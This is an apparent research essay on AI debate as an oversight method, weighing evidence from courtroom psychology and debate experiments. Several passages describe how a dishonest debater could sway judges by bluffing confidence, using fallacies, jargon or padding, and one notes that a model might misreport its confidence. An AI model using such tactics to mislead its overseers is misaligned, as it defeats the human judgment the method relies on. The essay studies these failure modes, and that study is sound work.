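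A debater's confidence in its closing speech resembles Thompson's trial testimony more than her first, hesitant choice. Wixted and Wells also assume that the witness is honest, but a debater with the wrong answer has a strong incentive to sound certain. The nearest equivalent to a first identification would be the answer and confidence rating a model gives before it is assigned a side. The judge could see that confidence rating alongside the debate, although a model that expected this might misreport it.

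### When a confident speaker makes a mistake

Confidence can also backfire. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, found that an error hurt witnesses more if they had been confident about it. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, describes one of their experiments, in which college students judged two witnesses to a car accident. At first the students found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, the students found the unconfident witness more credible.

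MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney ran two further experiments in which participants had to choose between opposing witnesses, much as a debate judge does. They conclude that people rely on confidence until they learn something about a witness's calibration, which is how well the witness's confidence matches their accuracy. When a well-calibrated witness is 80% sure of each of several claims, about 80% of those claims are correct.

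This looks like a natural penalty for bluffing, but participants knew about the errors because the experimenters revealed them. A debate judge hears only the opponent's allegation of an error, which the confident debater will probably deny. Suppose that confident wording raises a debater's chance of winning by g if the judge misses the error and lowers it by l if the judge sees it. If the judge sees the error with probability q, bluffing pays when

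(1 − q)g > ql, or q < g/(g + l)

If bluffing gained a debater 5 percentage points when the judge missed the error and lost them 15 when the judge saw it, bluffing would help on average unless the judge saw at least a quarter of the errors. Verified quotations make it easier to see errors about what a text says, but they help less when the error is in technical reasoning that the judge can't follow. A judge who can't check allegations may also punish an honest debater for an error that the opponent made up.

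### Hedging and fluency

Speakers convey confidence even when they don't say how sure they are. In *Speech Style and Impression Formation in a Court Setting*, Erickson and colleagues (1978) gave participants the same facts in two styles of testimony. The "powerless" version was full of hedges such as "sort of", intensifiers such as "very", hesitations, and statements with the intonation of a question. The "powerful" version had few of these. Participants found the powerful speaker more credible.

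Hesitation and intonation mostly disappear in a written debate, but hedges remain. An honest debater uses them to report uncertainty, so a judge who marks debaters down for writing "probably" gives them a reason to leave it out even when they lack grounds for certainty.

Processing fluency is the ease with which people take something in or bring it to mind, and people often treat that ease as a sign of truth. For example, Wixted and Wells note that witnesses become more confident when they prepare for cross-examination. Rehearsal presumably makes the memory more vivid and easier to retrieve, so it seems more true even if it is false. In AI debate, language models write fluently on either side of a question, so how easily an argument reads should be very weak evidence to the judge of whether it is right.

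Technical vocabulary can make a speaker sound like an expert, though fluency would seem to favour plain language. One recent experiment tested jargon and three other rhetorical techniques on people judging AI debates.

### Rhetoric in AI debates

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) used language models to write 68 debates about four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent person whom many readers of the original puzzle had suspected. Each side described the case, argued for its accusation and then gave a rebuttal. Both debaters could read the whole story and were told not to invent facts, while the human judges read only the debate.

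Each story had one unmanipulated debate. In the other 64 debates, the researchers regenerated one side's argument and rebuttal using one of four techniques:

- *Anchoring:* the debater keeps returning to facts from its opening speech, so that they frame the rest of the case.
- *Fallacies:* the debater relies on a faulty form of argument, such as a straw man or a false dilemma.
- *Jargon:* the debater uses legal or forensic-sounding terms that add nothing to the argument.
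- *Verbosity:* the debater uses more words and gives an additional supporting reason.

Half of the manipulated speeches argued that the true culprit was guilty, and half argued that the innocent suspect was. This let Liu and colleagues measure persuasion separately from accuracy.

They recruited 400 people online and excluded 31, nearly all for reading implausibly fast. The remaining 369 each judged one debate and could earn a 50-cent bonus for finding the culprit. The first speaker won 66.9% of the votes when their side used one of the techniques and 49.7% when the second speaker's side did. The side using a technique gained an average of 8.6 percentage points, which is half of that difference (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

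| Technique | Shift towards the manipulated side (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

No single technique had a statistically significant effect, which is unsurprising with only about 75 judges for each. There was no evidence that some techniques worked better than others. Verbosity had the largest estimated effect, but the verbose version also gave an additional reason, so it changed more than style.

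The 8.6-point effect of rhetoric may not hold for debates generally. These judges were right only about 52% of the time, and did no better in the unmanipulated debates. People who can't work out the answer from the evidence are probably more easily swayed by style. Michael and colleagues' judges, who were right in 84% of debates, might have been harder to sway.

The opponent also had no chance to respond to the manipulation. Liu and colleagues argue that presentation can sway judges even when the other side can reply, but they left the other side's speeches unchanged from the original debate. Nobody pointed out the fallacies or explained the jargon, which is much of what an opponent is supposed to do.

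The researchers also selected the debates for their effect on AI judges. They showed each manipulated debate to six models and rewrote it unless at least one switched to the manipulated side and none switched away from it. Ordinary jargon or padding would presumably have a smaller effect, although training debaters to win also selects for wording that persuades judges.

As a judge, GPT-5.4 identified the culprit in all four unmanipulated debates. But in the 32 debates where the manipulation favoured the innocent suspect's accuser, it switched to the wrong answer 23 times. The selection procedure inflates that number, but GPT-5.4's accuracy on the unmanipulated debates clearly gave it little protection against the manipulation.

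### What the judges noticed

After giving their verdicts, the human judges answered questions about bias, which the researchers defined as features of style, presentation or reasoning that might influence a judge. The judges reported bias in 55% of the manipulated debates and 49% of the unmanipulated ones. This difference gives a d′ of about 0.17, so they were roughly as bad at detecting manipulation as people are at detecting lies. Only 30% of those who read a manipulated debate identified the manipulated side, and 11% identified the technique.

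Judges who correctly identified the side using the technique voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Noticing the technique may have protected them, but some may have decided only after voting that the side they had rejected was the one using it. They were no better at finding the culprit (52% against 51%), which makes sense because half of the manipulated speeches argued for the right answer. Judges who distrust a speech for its style still need another way to tell whether its conclusion is true.

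Judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time, and judges who said they were very familiar with detective puzzles did somewhat worse than the rest.

More hopefully, among the 242 judges whose written explanations Liu and colleagues analysed, those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else. But almost all of this advantage comes from one story, about a stolen necklace, in which heel marks pointed to the culprit. There, judges who relied on physical evidence were right in 29 of 34 cases and the others in 4 of 16. In the story about a missing quarterback, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest (63% against 76%), and in the other two stories hardly anyone cited it. Telling judges to look for physical evidence might therefore help only when the decisive clue is physical.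 Relying on physical evidence also didn't protect judges from rhetoric, since those who did so still sided with the manipulated debater 69% of the time.

### Speaking first or last

Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the true answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the unmanipulated debates the gap was larger, at 75% against 32%. The researchers interpret these gaps as an advantage for the first speaker.

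But the same side always spoke first in each story. The culprit's accuser opened the debates about the quarterback and the necklace, while the innocent suspect's accuser opened those about a missing briefcase and a stolen trophy. Comparing the two speaking orders therefore also means comparing different stories, and the first pair may have been easier to judge. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 72% for the quarterback to 29% for the briefcase. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to rerun the same stories with the speaking order reversed.

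Speaking order may have mattered. In the four unmanipulated debates, 71% of the human judges chose the first speaker. The six AI judges read the same debates and chose the first speaker in only 9 of 24 verdicts. If the first speakers had simply had stronger cases, the AI judges would probably have favored them too. Four debates are too few to be sure, though.

An experiment with a different AI judge found a clear advantage for the second speaker. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. In one format the debaters took turns, so the second could read the first's latest argument before replying and had the last word. The second debater won significantly more than half the time in five of the six model pairings.

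The second speaker had the last word in Liu and colleagues' debates too, yet people leaned towards the first, so designers can't assume they know which position will help a debater. In Carro and colleagues' other format, both debaters wrote each round's argument without seeing the other's, and the judge saw the arguments in both orders. This removes the second speaker's extra information and cancels any simple preference for a position. But it can't make an uninformed judge accurate. If Liu and colleagues' gap was entirely due to order, averaging the two orders would still leave accuracy at about 52%.

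### How sure AI debaters are

A debater's confidence is useful to a judge only if it varies with how good the debater's case is. In Prasad and Nguyen (2025), *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ten models held 60 debates on policy questions. After each of its three speeches, a model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning. The two sides' chances should add up to 100, so the bets should average 50, but the average was 72.9 after the opening speech and 83.3 after the last. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished with a bet of at least 75.

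The average bet rose from 64.1 to 75.2 even when the models debated copies of themselves, so they weren't merely assuming that they were better than their opponents. When Prasad and Nguyen told them that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their average bet started at 50.0 but finished at 57.1. Prasad and Nguyen compare this with an earlier study in which college debaters gave themselves a 65% chance on average. Overconfidence therefore isn't unique to AI, though the students' estimates varied much more than the models' did.

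These models date from early 2025 or before, and their successors may be better calibrated. The debaters also bet on winning rather than on being right, and one with a false answer might reasonably expect to win if the judge seems gullible. But the two sides can't both be right to expect a win in the same debate. If debaters grow more confident whatever their opponents argue, their final confidence doesn't indicate which of them is right.

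Carro and colleagues looked for a different connection between what debaters believe and how they argue. They asked each model every question five times, reworded it, and kept only questions on which all the models' answers stayed consistent. The models debated more persuasively when they defended the positions they had chosen earlier. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

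That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The questions had no agreed right answers, so the experiment couldn't test whether true answers tend to win. On a given question, the judge also chose the same position in about 85% of the debates, whichever models were arguing. If the debaters and the judge tend to share opinions, a model defending its own opinion will usually also be defending the judge's.

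A second result from Carro and colleagues is harder to fit with the premise. They gave GPT-5 pairs of arguments by the same model, one for the position the model had chosen earlier and one against it. GPT-5 tended to rate the arguments against the model's own position as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also used more evidence and attacked the other side more, yet the positions they defended won less often. Asking judges to grade argument quality could therefore produce different winners from asking them which answer is right.

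### Does style cancel out?

One reply to all this is that both debaters can use the same rhetoric, so its effects should cancel. Liu and colleagues didn't test this, because they never manipulated both sides of the same debate. The earlier formula for choosing between two speakers can show when the reply would work. Let s be the advantage that style gives to the honest debater, measured on the same scale as d′. The chance of a correct verdict is then

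P = Φ((d′ + s)/√2)

The votes in Liu and colleagues' study give a rough value for s. The first speaker's share of the vote corresponds to a z of 0.44 when the rhetorical manipulation helped that speaker and −0.01 when it helped the opponent. Half the difference is about 0.22, and multiplying that by √2 gives an s of 0.31. By this estimate, the rhetoric affected judges more than the average difference between truths and lies does in lie-detection experiments, where d′ is 0.20.

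The table applies that value to a judge with ordinary lie-detection ability and to one as accurate as Michael and colleagues' judges:

| Who uses the rhetoric | Judge with d′ = 0.20 | Judge with d′ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side, or both equally | 56% | 84% |
| Only the honest side | 64% | 89% |
| Only the dishonest side | 47% | 78% |
| Each side in a random half of debates | 55% | 83% |

Rhetoric of this strength barely lowers average accuracy if debaters use it at random, because the debates in which it helps the honest side offset those in which it helps the dishonest side. It still makes individual verdicts less reliable as evidence of who argued better. Accuracy falls much further when the dishonest side uses it more than the honest side does, and the weaker judge then does worse than a coin toss.

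Whether that happens depends on the technique. Either side can write at length or use technical terms. But an honest debater won't claim certainty it doesn't have, and a fair one won't use a straw man, so a debater without those scruples has more techniques to choose from. Using the same model on both sides doesn't guarantee the same style either, since Carro and colleagues' models wrote differently depending on whether they were defending their earlier position.

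Rhetoric can do harm even when it is perfectly matched and gives neither debater an advantage, because it takes up space. Michael and colleagues' debaters had 750 characters per turn, so every sentence of padding would have left less room for quotations and rebuttals. If padding by both sides halved the stronger judge's d′ to 0.7, accuracy would fall from 84% to 69%.

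## Whether hearing two opposing sides improves judgment

Legal systems differ in who gathers the evidence. In an adversarial procedure, used in common-law countries such as the United States, each party investigates and presents its own case while the judge or jury mostly listens. In an inquisitorial procedure, common in continental Europe, Japan and Latin America, an official takes charge of the evidence. Lawyers have long argued about which is better at finding the truth, and psychologists and economists have compared them in the laboratory since the 1970s.

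AI debate is adversarial. The inquisitorial alternative would be a single AI system that investigates neutrally and reports what it finds. Michael and colleagues point out that somebody would first have to train that system to seek the truth, which is the problem debate is meant to solve. Crombag (2003) reports in *Adversarial or Inquisitorial* that participants in experiments invariably prefer adversarial procedures, whichever kind their own country uses. This preference may reflect a desire for control over one's own case more than the procedures' accuracy.

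### How advocates select the evidence

In 1972 Thibaut, Walker and Lind tested the legal theorist Lon Fuller's claim that adversarial presentation weakens the effect of a decision-maker's initial bias. They had two people present the facts in one version of the experiment and one person present them in the other, and the results supported Fuller's claim.

Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, then studied the advocates. They gave 104 first-year law students a case in which Adams had stabbed his gambling friend Zemp with a piece of glass, after Zemp knocked him to the floor of a tavern and threw something at him. The students had to investigate whether Adams had acted in self-defence. They had five chances to buy facts, at a rising price, and then chose which ones to pass on to the court.

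Half the students were partisans. Each represented one of the two men and expected to earn more if he won. The other half were told to help the court reach a fair and accurate decision, and their pay didn't depend on the result. Lind and colleagues also controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student found favoured the student's side.

| Facts favouring the student's side | Average bought by partisans facing a partisan | Average bought by neutral students facing a neutral student |
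|---|---|---|
| 25% | 27.5 | 19.0 |
| 50% | 19.6 | 21.6 |
| 75% | 17.0 | 23.5 |

Partisans searched significantly harder than neutral students only when the facts were against them. They then passed on almost nothing that hurt their client. When 25% of the facts favoured one side and 75% favoured the other, two partisans together gave the court a mix of about 36% to 64%. Two neutral students left the mix at 25% to 75%.

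The extra searching explains the shift. The partisan with the weak case found about 27.5 × 0.25 = 6.9 favourable facts, and the one with the strong case found about 17.0 × 0.75 = 12.8. If both presented only those facts, the weak side would supply 35% of the evidence, compared with 25% if both had bought the same number of facts. Competition didn't increase the total number of different facts that reached the court, which was between 18 and 21 under every arrangement.

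Lind and colleagues see an advantage in this because the first facts an investigator finds may be unrepresentative by chance, and the losing side has a reason to keep looking. But if those facts were representative, the extra searching makes the weaker case look stronger than it is. Most AI debate protocols help the weaker case even more by giving both sides equal space, so a judge who only counted arguments would find most debates tied.

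Pairing a partisan student with a neutral one shifted an even mix to roughly 60% to 40% in the partisan's favour. An AI debater that volunteers the weaknesses of its own case might be at a similar disadvantage against an opponent that doesn't. Nobody decided the stabbing case, so the experiment can't show how much any of this would have changed verdicts.

### Who knows about the decisive fact

In an experiment published in 2000, Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek compared how well adversarial and inquisitorial procedures uncover a hidden fact. Each dispute had a "Mr. Right", who deserved to win, and a "Mr. Wrong", who deserved to lose. In the adversarial procedure, the two parties controlled the evidence and a referee stayed passive until the decision. In the inquisitorial procedure, the referee controlled the investigation and the parties were merely witnesses.

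The better procedure depended on what Mr. Right knew. When only Mr. Wrong knew the fact that discredited him, the inquisitorial procedure revealed more and produced more accurate decisions. When Mr. Right had a clue about that fact, the adversarial procedure did better, presumably because the clue told him what to ask about.

AI debate experiments usually resemble the version with the clue, since both debaters can read the same text. Two copies of one model also have much the same information. The version without the clue is closer to an obfuscated argument, which contains an error that the honest debater can't find.

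*Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (Block and Parker, 2000) examined the disputes in which the decisive fact never came out. People deciding under the adversarial procedure were more likely to split the stake equally than those deciding under the inquisitorial one, and a later analysis found them less accurate. This contradicted Shin's model in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, in which the adversarial procedure is better even if the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties. Shin's arbitrator draws the correct inference when neither side proves its case, but Block and Parker's participants didn't. A debate judge who has to pick a winner can't split the stake, though one who reports probabilities can at least answer 50% when the decisive evidence is missing.

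Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compare the two procedures as statistical estimators. Their adversarial court relies on the most favourable piece of evidence from each side, while their inquisitorial court averages a sample. They find that neither is always better. This is plausible because, if evidence is spread evenly between two sharp limits, the midpoint of the two extremes estimates the centre more precisely than the average does. The average is more precise if most of the evidence lies near the centre and a few pieces lie far out. Debate should therefore be riskier on questions where each side can find a few outliers to quote.

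### When competition should reveal the truth

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, a 1980s paper by the economists Milgrom and Roberts, shows when a decision-maker can learn the truth from people with a stake in the decision. In their model, the parties offer verifiable information, so they can hide facts but can't invent them.

A sophisticated decision-maker may not need to hear opposing sides. Suppose a seller knows whether a car is excellent, average or poor and can prove it. A seller with an excellent car shows the proof. A buyer who sees no proof concludes that the car isn't excellent, so a seller with an average car gains by proving that it is average. Only sellers of poor cars stay silent, so the buyer can infer that a silent seller's car is poor.

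A naive buyer believes whatever the seller proves but infers nothing from silence, so the seller of a poor car can simply keep quiet. Competition can protect such a person if the parties want opposite things:

1. Let *d** be the decision that the naive person would make after seeing all the evidence.
2. Suppose that the evidence shown so far would lead to a different decision, *d*.
3. Because the parties' interests are opposed, one of them prefers *d** to *d*.
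4. That party can bring about *d** by revealing everything, so it won't let *d* stand.

The correct decision is the only one that neither party has a reason to overturn. Gentzkow and Kamenica state the general condition that, whatever the truth is, at least one party must want it known. A debate between a right and a wrong answer always meets this condition because the debater with the right answer wants the judge to see the truth.

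The argument also requires that debater to have the evidence and be able to prove it, and a judge with enough time and ability to understand the proof. Verified quotations from a short story come close to meeting these requirements, but a chain of specialist reasoning may not.

Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey examined what happens when debates are short. In their 2019 model of AI debate, the debaters reveal one feature of the world at a time, and the judge can trust each revealed feature but never sees the rest. They propose rating a debate design by how accurate the most persuasive answer is. Even in this simple model, debaters may have an incentive to confuse the judge or to stall.

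Suppose ten equally important facts bear on a question, and seven of them favour the true answer. If each side reveals one fact per round, the debate is tied after three rounds, and the false side runs out of facts only in the fourth. If one fact matters far more than the others, a single round may be enough. But some questions depend on how facts combine. If the question is whether an even number of ten switches are on, a judge who has seen nine of them, chosen at random, still knows nothing about the answer. A losing debater has an incentive to steer the debate towards such questions.

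### Two experts who know the answer

*Nothing But the Truth?* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) reports an experiment that closely resembles AI debate. In it, 324 students worked on mathematics problems from the SAT, a US college entrance test. Each problem had two possible answers and a 60-second time limit. Students gained 50 cents for a correct answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one and could leave a problem blank.

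Before each problem, two randomly chosen participants, the "experts", saw the correct answer. One earned 50 cents for every other participant who got the problem right, and the other earned 50 cents for everyone who got it wrong. Everybody knew about this arrangement, but not which expert was which.

In the simplest version, each expert could only name an answer. In theory, this should not help listeners, because they cannot tell which expert is honest. Participants were about 14 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than people who worked alone, but the 95% confidence interval ran from just below zero to 28. The benefit came from problems on which both experts named the right answer. In a debate with assigned answers, the two sides never agree, so that benefit disappears.

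In another version, the experts also gave reasons. Each had three turns and could pick from a list of correct and incorrect reasons or write their own. The other participants then read the transcript. The honest expert always gave the right answer, and the other expert always gave the wrong one. Even so, participants who read the transcript were about 44 percentage points more likely to be right than people who worked alone (95% confidence interval 33 to 56).

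This measure counts blanks as wrong, so the experts' reasons might have raised scores merely by encouraging people to guess. But random guessing earns nothing on average, and participants who read the reasons earned 13 to 15 cents more per problem, so they must have learned something from the exchange.

SAT problems suit a format with two opposing sides, since a student who can't find the solution can often recognise it. But *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) found that competing testimony alone didn't bring less sophisticated participants up to the level of sophisticated ones.

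### Debates about a hidden text

Early experiments with debate for AI oversight were discouraging. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested one-turn and two-turn debates between people about hard reading-comprehension questions. Neither format significantly improved judges' accuracy. The judges could look at the whole text for 90 seconds, so they may have learned more from skimming it than from the debaters.

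A year later, Michael and colleagues hid the text completely from judges, who reached 84% accuracy in debates and 74% in consultancies (p = 0.04). They suggest that the result was better because the text was hidden, judges could question the debaters, and debates had no fixed length, so a debater could never be sure of having the last word.

The consultants supplied more evidence than the debaters, revealing an average of 5.8% of the story per consultancy, compared with 3.5% per debate. As with the law students, competition changed which facts the judge saw but didn't bring out more of them. Michael and colleagues read the transcripts that ended in wrong verdicts, roughly 25 in each format. In 52% of those from consultancies, the judge had failed to get a key piece of evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

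The wrong verdicts in debates show where Milgrom and Roberts's argument failed. In 46% of them, the honest debater left out important evidence. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument, and in 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before anyone could reply to the opening statements. Some verdicts had more than one of these problems.

When GPT-4 replaced the human speakers, debate lost its advantage, and judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used and rarely responded to its opponent's arguments. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when the GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%).

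*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of questions with a better AI debater, GPT-4-Turbo. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 possible arguments, and another model selected the one most likely to persuade a judge. Debates and consultancies each had three rounds and a total limit of 900 words.

| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
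|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The human judges were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. AI judges with access to the whole text were right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed about 60% of the gap in accuracy between knowing nothing about the story and reading it.

Letting people question the debaters made no difference to accuracy, which makes Michael and colleagues' explanation based on questioning less likely. Khan and colleagues' debates worked with a fixed three rounds, so debates don't have to be open-ended to work. The most plausible remaining reason that the later experiments succeeded and Parrish and colleagues' failed is that the later ones hid the text, although their debaters were also different.

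More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, but more persuasive consultants led to less accurate ones. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusion to debates with verified evidence. Without it, they note, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story in which that answer was right, and the judge could not tell.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Hardly anyone has an opinion about an obscure science-fiction story, so these experiments couldn't test whether debate works on people who have already made up their minds. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) therefore used claims about COVID-19 in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on the pandemic and 34 sceptics, who judged 121 claims in 896 sessions. GPT-4o,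 an OpenAI model from 2024, played the debaters and consultants and could cite reference sources. Participants judged each claim before and after three rounds.

| Judges | Before → after debate | Before → after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Mainstream and sceptical judges both gained about seven points from debate. The mainstream judges scored 15.2 points higher after debates than after consultancies, but for the sceptics the gap was only 4.7 points and could easily be chance (p = 0.2). The two groups were almost equally accurate to begin with, so a person's general outlook on COVID-19 was evidently a poor guide to how well they judged these particular claims.

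The mainstream judges did worse in consultancies partly because wrong consultants talked them out of right answers. Mainstream judges who began with the right answer kept it in only 39.5% of sessions when the consultant argued against it, compared with 60.9% for the sceptics. But the sceptics were nearly as likely to correct a wrong answer when the consultant argued for the right one, changing their minds 72.1% of the time, compared with 77.5% for the mainstream judges.

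The results here only partly support Fuller's claim about bias. Of the judges who were highly confident in the right answer at the start, 13.1% abandoned it after a debate, compared with 26.7% after a consultancy. But debate was no better than consultancy at correcting judges who were highly confident in a wrong answer. Of these, 33.3% changed their minds after a debate and 41.9% after a consultancy, a difference that may be due to chance.

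Consultancy also left judges overconfident. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a judge gives and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so after consultancies they would have done better by always answering 50%. Michael and colleagues found a similar result with a different scoring rule. Judges of human consultants averaged −1.24, including the penalty for extra rounds, which is worse than the −1 they would have scored by answering 50% at the start.

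AI judges did at least as well as people on the COVID-19 claims. They were right in 69.8% of debates by default and 78.5% when Rahman and colleagues gave them personas modelled on different kinds of people.

### When nothing is hidden from the judge

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether debate helps when the judge can see everything the debaters see. The study used 128 questions from each of nine tasks. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't. The other six had no hidden material and covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, and one of these six included images. The debaters were Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones.

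Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on every task, but whether it beat a judge answering alone depended on the task. Debate helped judges who could not see the article, though letting them read it would have helped more. On the other tasks, debate gave judges weaker than the debaters a small advantage or none. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is partly because developers usually train models to answer questions and rarely to judge debates. The models are also now old, but the difference between the two kinds of task is hard to explain by age alone, because the same models took part in both.

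In both the legal and the AI experiments, opposition seems to help most when each side holds facts that the judge lacks. Block and colleagues' adversarial procedure did well when Mr. Right knew something the referee needed to hear, and Lind and colleagues' partisans found extra facts when their side was short of them. If the judge already has the facts, the debaters can only add arguments about them, and a judge who couldn't solve the problem may not be able to tell which argument is sound. Mock jurors seem to have this difficulty with science. According to a summary in *Expert Evidence*, hearing an opposing expert made them more sceptical of expert evidence without making them more sensitive to its quality.

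Boudreau and McCubbins's result doesn't fit this explanation perfectly. Their participants could see the whole mathematics problem and still gained a great deal from the experts' reasons. Perhaps debaters don't have to reveal a hidden fact, as long as they add something the judge didn't have and can check, such as a step in a school mathematics problem or a verified quotation. Rahman and colleagues' debaters had references that most judges had presumably never read, which may explain why debate helped there too.

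### Is consultancy too easy to beat?

Many of the favourable results compare debate with consultancy. Kenton and colleagues concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because few people would consult an adviser who is wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues, who meant it as a worst case, reply that dishonesty may become more common and harder to detect as models get better at arguing.

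Some evidence also favours debate without relying on a comparison with consultancy. Rahman and colleagues' judges improved on their own earlier answers, and Khan and colleagues' judges did far better with debates than with no help. In a 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, human judges gained from debate but not from consultancy.

Some of debate's lead over consultancy comes from hearing two speakers instead of one. The earlier estimate, that a second speaker would raise judges' accuracy in Michael and colleagues' study from 74% to about 82%, assumed that judges were unbiased. The formula for two contradictory speakers gives a better estimate if we calculate d′ from how often judges believed honest and dishonest consultants. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judges in that study 40% of the time. Since the judges' overall accuracy was 74%, they must have believed honest consultants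 about 88% of the time. These rates give a d′ of 1.43 and an expected accuracy of 84% with two speakers.

| Experiment | Consultancy | Expected with two speakers | Actual debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human speakers | 74% | 84% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 speakers | 80% | 89% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 60% | 68% | 70% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 78% | at least 86% | 88% |
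| Khan and colleagues, AI judges | 54% | at least 56% | 76% |

The table's expected figure for Khan and colleagues is calculated as if their AI judges were equally good at recognising right and wrong consultants, which gives the lowest value. But the judges may have scored only 54% because they believed nearly every consultant, in which case the expected figure would be much higher.

Human judges of debates between capable speakers were about as accurate as the formula predicts they would be without rebuttal. This estimate is as rough as the earlier one. Each debater had only half as much space as a consultant, which should have made debates harder to judge, and rebuttal may have offset that. A cleaner test would compare debate with two opposing consultants who never see each other's arguments.

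Another way to address the complaint about the baseline is to let the AI choose which answer to defend. Kenton and colleagues tested this in "open consultancy", where the consultant argues for the answer it prefers, and "open debate", where one debater argues for its preferred answer and an opponent argues for the other. In open consultancy, judges were equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen correctly or not. In open debate, they followed the AI's choice less often, and were slightly less accurate when it was right but much more accurate when it was wrong.

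The human results suggest a similar trade-off. Suppose that Michael and colleagues' judges accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, but from a consultant who was right 90% of the time. They would accept 88% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, for an overall accuracy of about 85%, slightly better than the 84% they achieved in debates. The two formats would be equally accurate if the consultant were right about 86% of the time. But in debates, the judges accepted the wrong answer only 16% of the time. Debate is therefore more useful for catching a mostly reliable system's mistakes than for raising overall accuracy.

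## Experts whose reasoning the judge cannot follow

Expert testimony is the closest courtroom equivalent of AI debate. When two expert witnesses disagree, jurors have to choose between people who know far more than they do, without first learning the subject. A debate judge faced with specialist reasoning is in much the same position.

*Complex Scientific Testimony* (Cooper, Bennett and Sukel, 1996) cites a survey of 529 US civil trials. Expert witnesses testified in 86% of the trials, with an average of nearly four per trial. In 57% of the trials, experts from the same general field testified on opposite sides. Jurors in long trials are unlikely to know the field, partly because lawyers can remove potential jurors who do.

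### Judging the argument or its source

According to dual-process theories of persuasion, people evaluate a message in one of two ways. In central processing they examine the content, so good arguments persuade them more than bad ones. In peripheral processing they rely on shortcuts, such as how many arguments there are or whether the speaker is an expert. Central processing takes effort, and people do it only if they are willing and able.

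A 1981 experiment by Petty and colleagues tested how people's willingness to evaluate an argument affects what persuades them. Participants heard a case for making students take comprehensive exams in their final year. The researchers attributed it either to the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education or to a local high-school class. Participants with little personal stake in the exams found the case much more persuasive when it was attributed to the Commission. Those with more at stake responded to the quality of the arguments instead.

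Jurors are presumably willing to follow an expert's reasoning, so Cooper and colleagues tested what happens when they are unable to. They showed 54 jury-eligible adults a one-hour video of a civil trial. The plaintiff blamed his cancer on PCBs, industrial chemicals he had been around at work. A biochemist testified for him and an epidemiologist for the company.

The researchers varied the biochemist's language and his credentials. In the simple version he said that PCBs caused liver disease, and in the complex version he used words such as "hepatomegalocytosis". Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that the two versions conveyed the same information. His credentials were either strong (degrees from prestigious universities and 45 published articles) or modest (degrees from obscure institutions and far fewer articles). The company's expert always had strong credentials and gave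 complex testimony.

| Biochemist's testimony | Biochemist's credentials | Sided with the plaintiff | Average estimate of the chance that PCBs caused the illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | Strong | 91% | 96% |
| Complex | Modest | 64% | 49% |
| Simple | Strong | 64% | 53% |
| Simple | Modest | 83% | 70% |

Strong credentials nearly doubled the jurors' estimate that PCBs were to blame when the testimony was complex, but didn't help when it was simple. This fits the theory, but each group had only 12 to 16 people. If the first two verdict figures represent 11 of 12 jurors and 10 of 16, the p-value for their difference is about 0.18, much higher than the 0.001 that Cooper and colleagues report. The estimates are better evidence than the verdicts that the effect of credentials depended on complexity (p < 0.001). But part of that result comes from the expert with modest credentials doing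 better with simple testimony, which the theory didn't predict and which could be chance.

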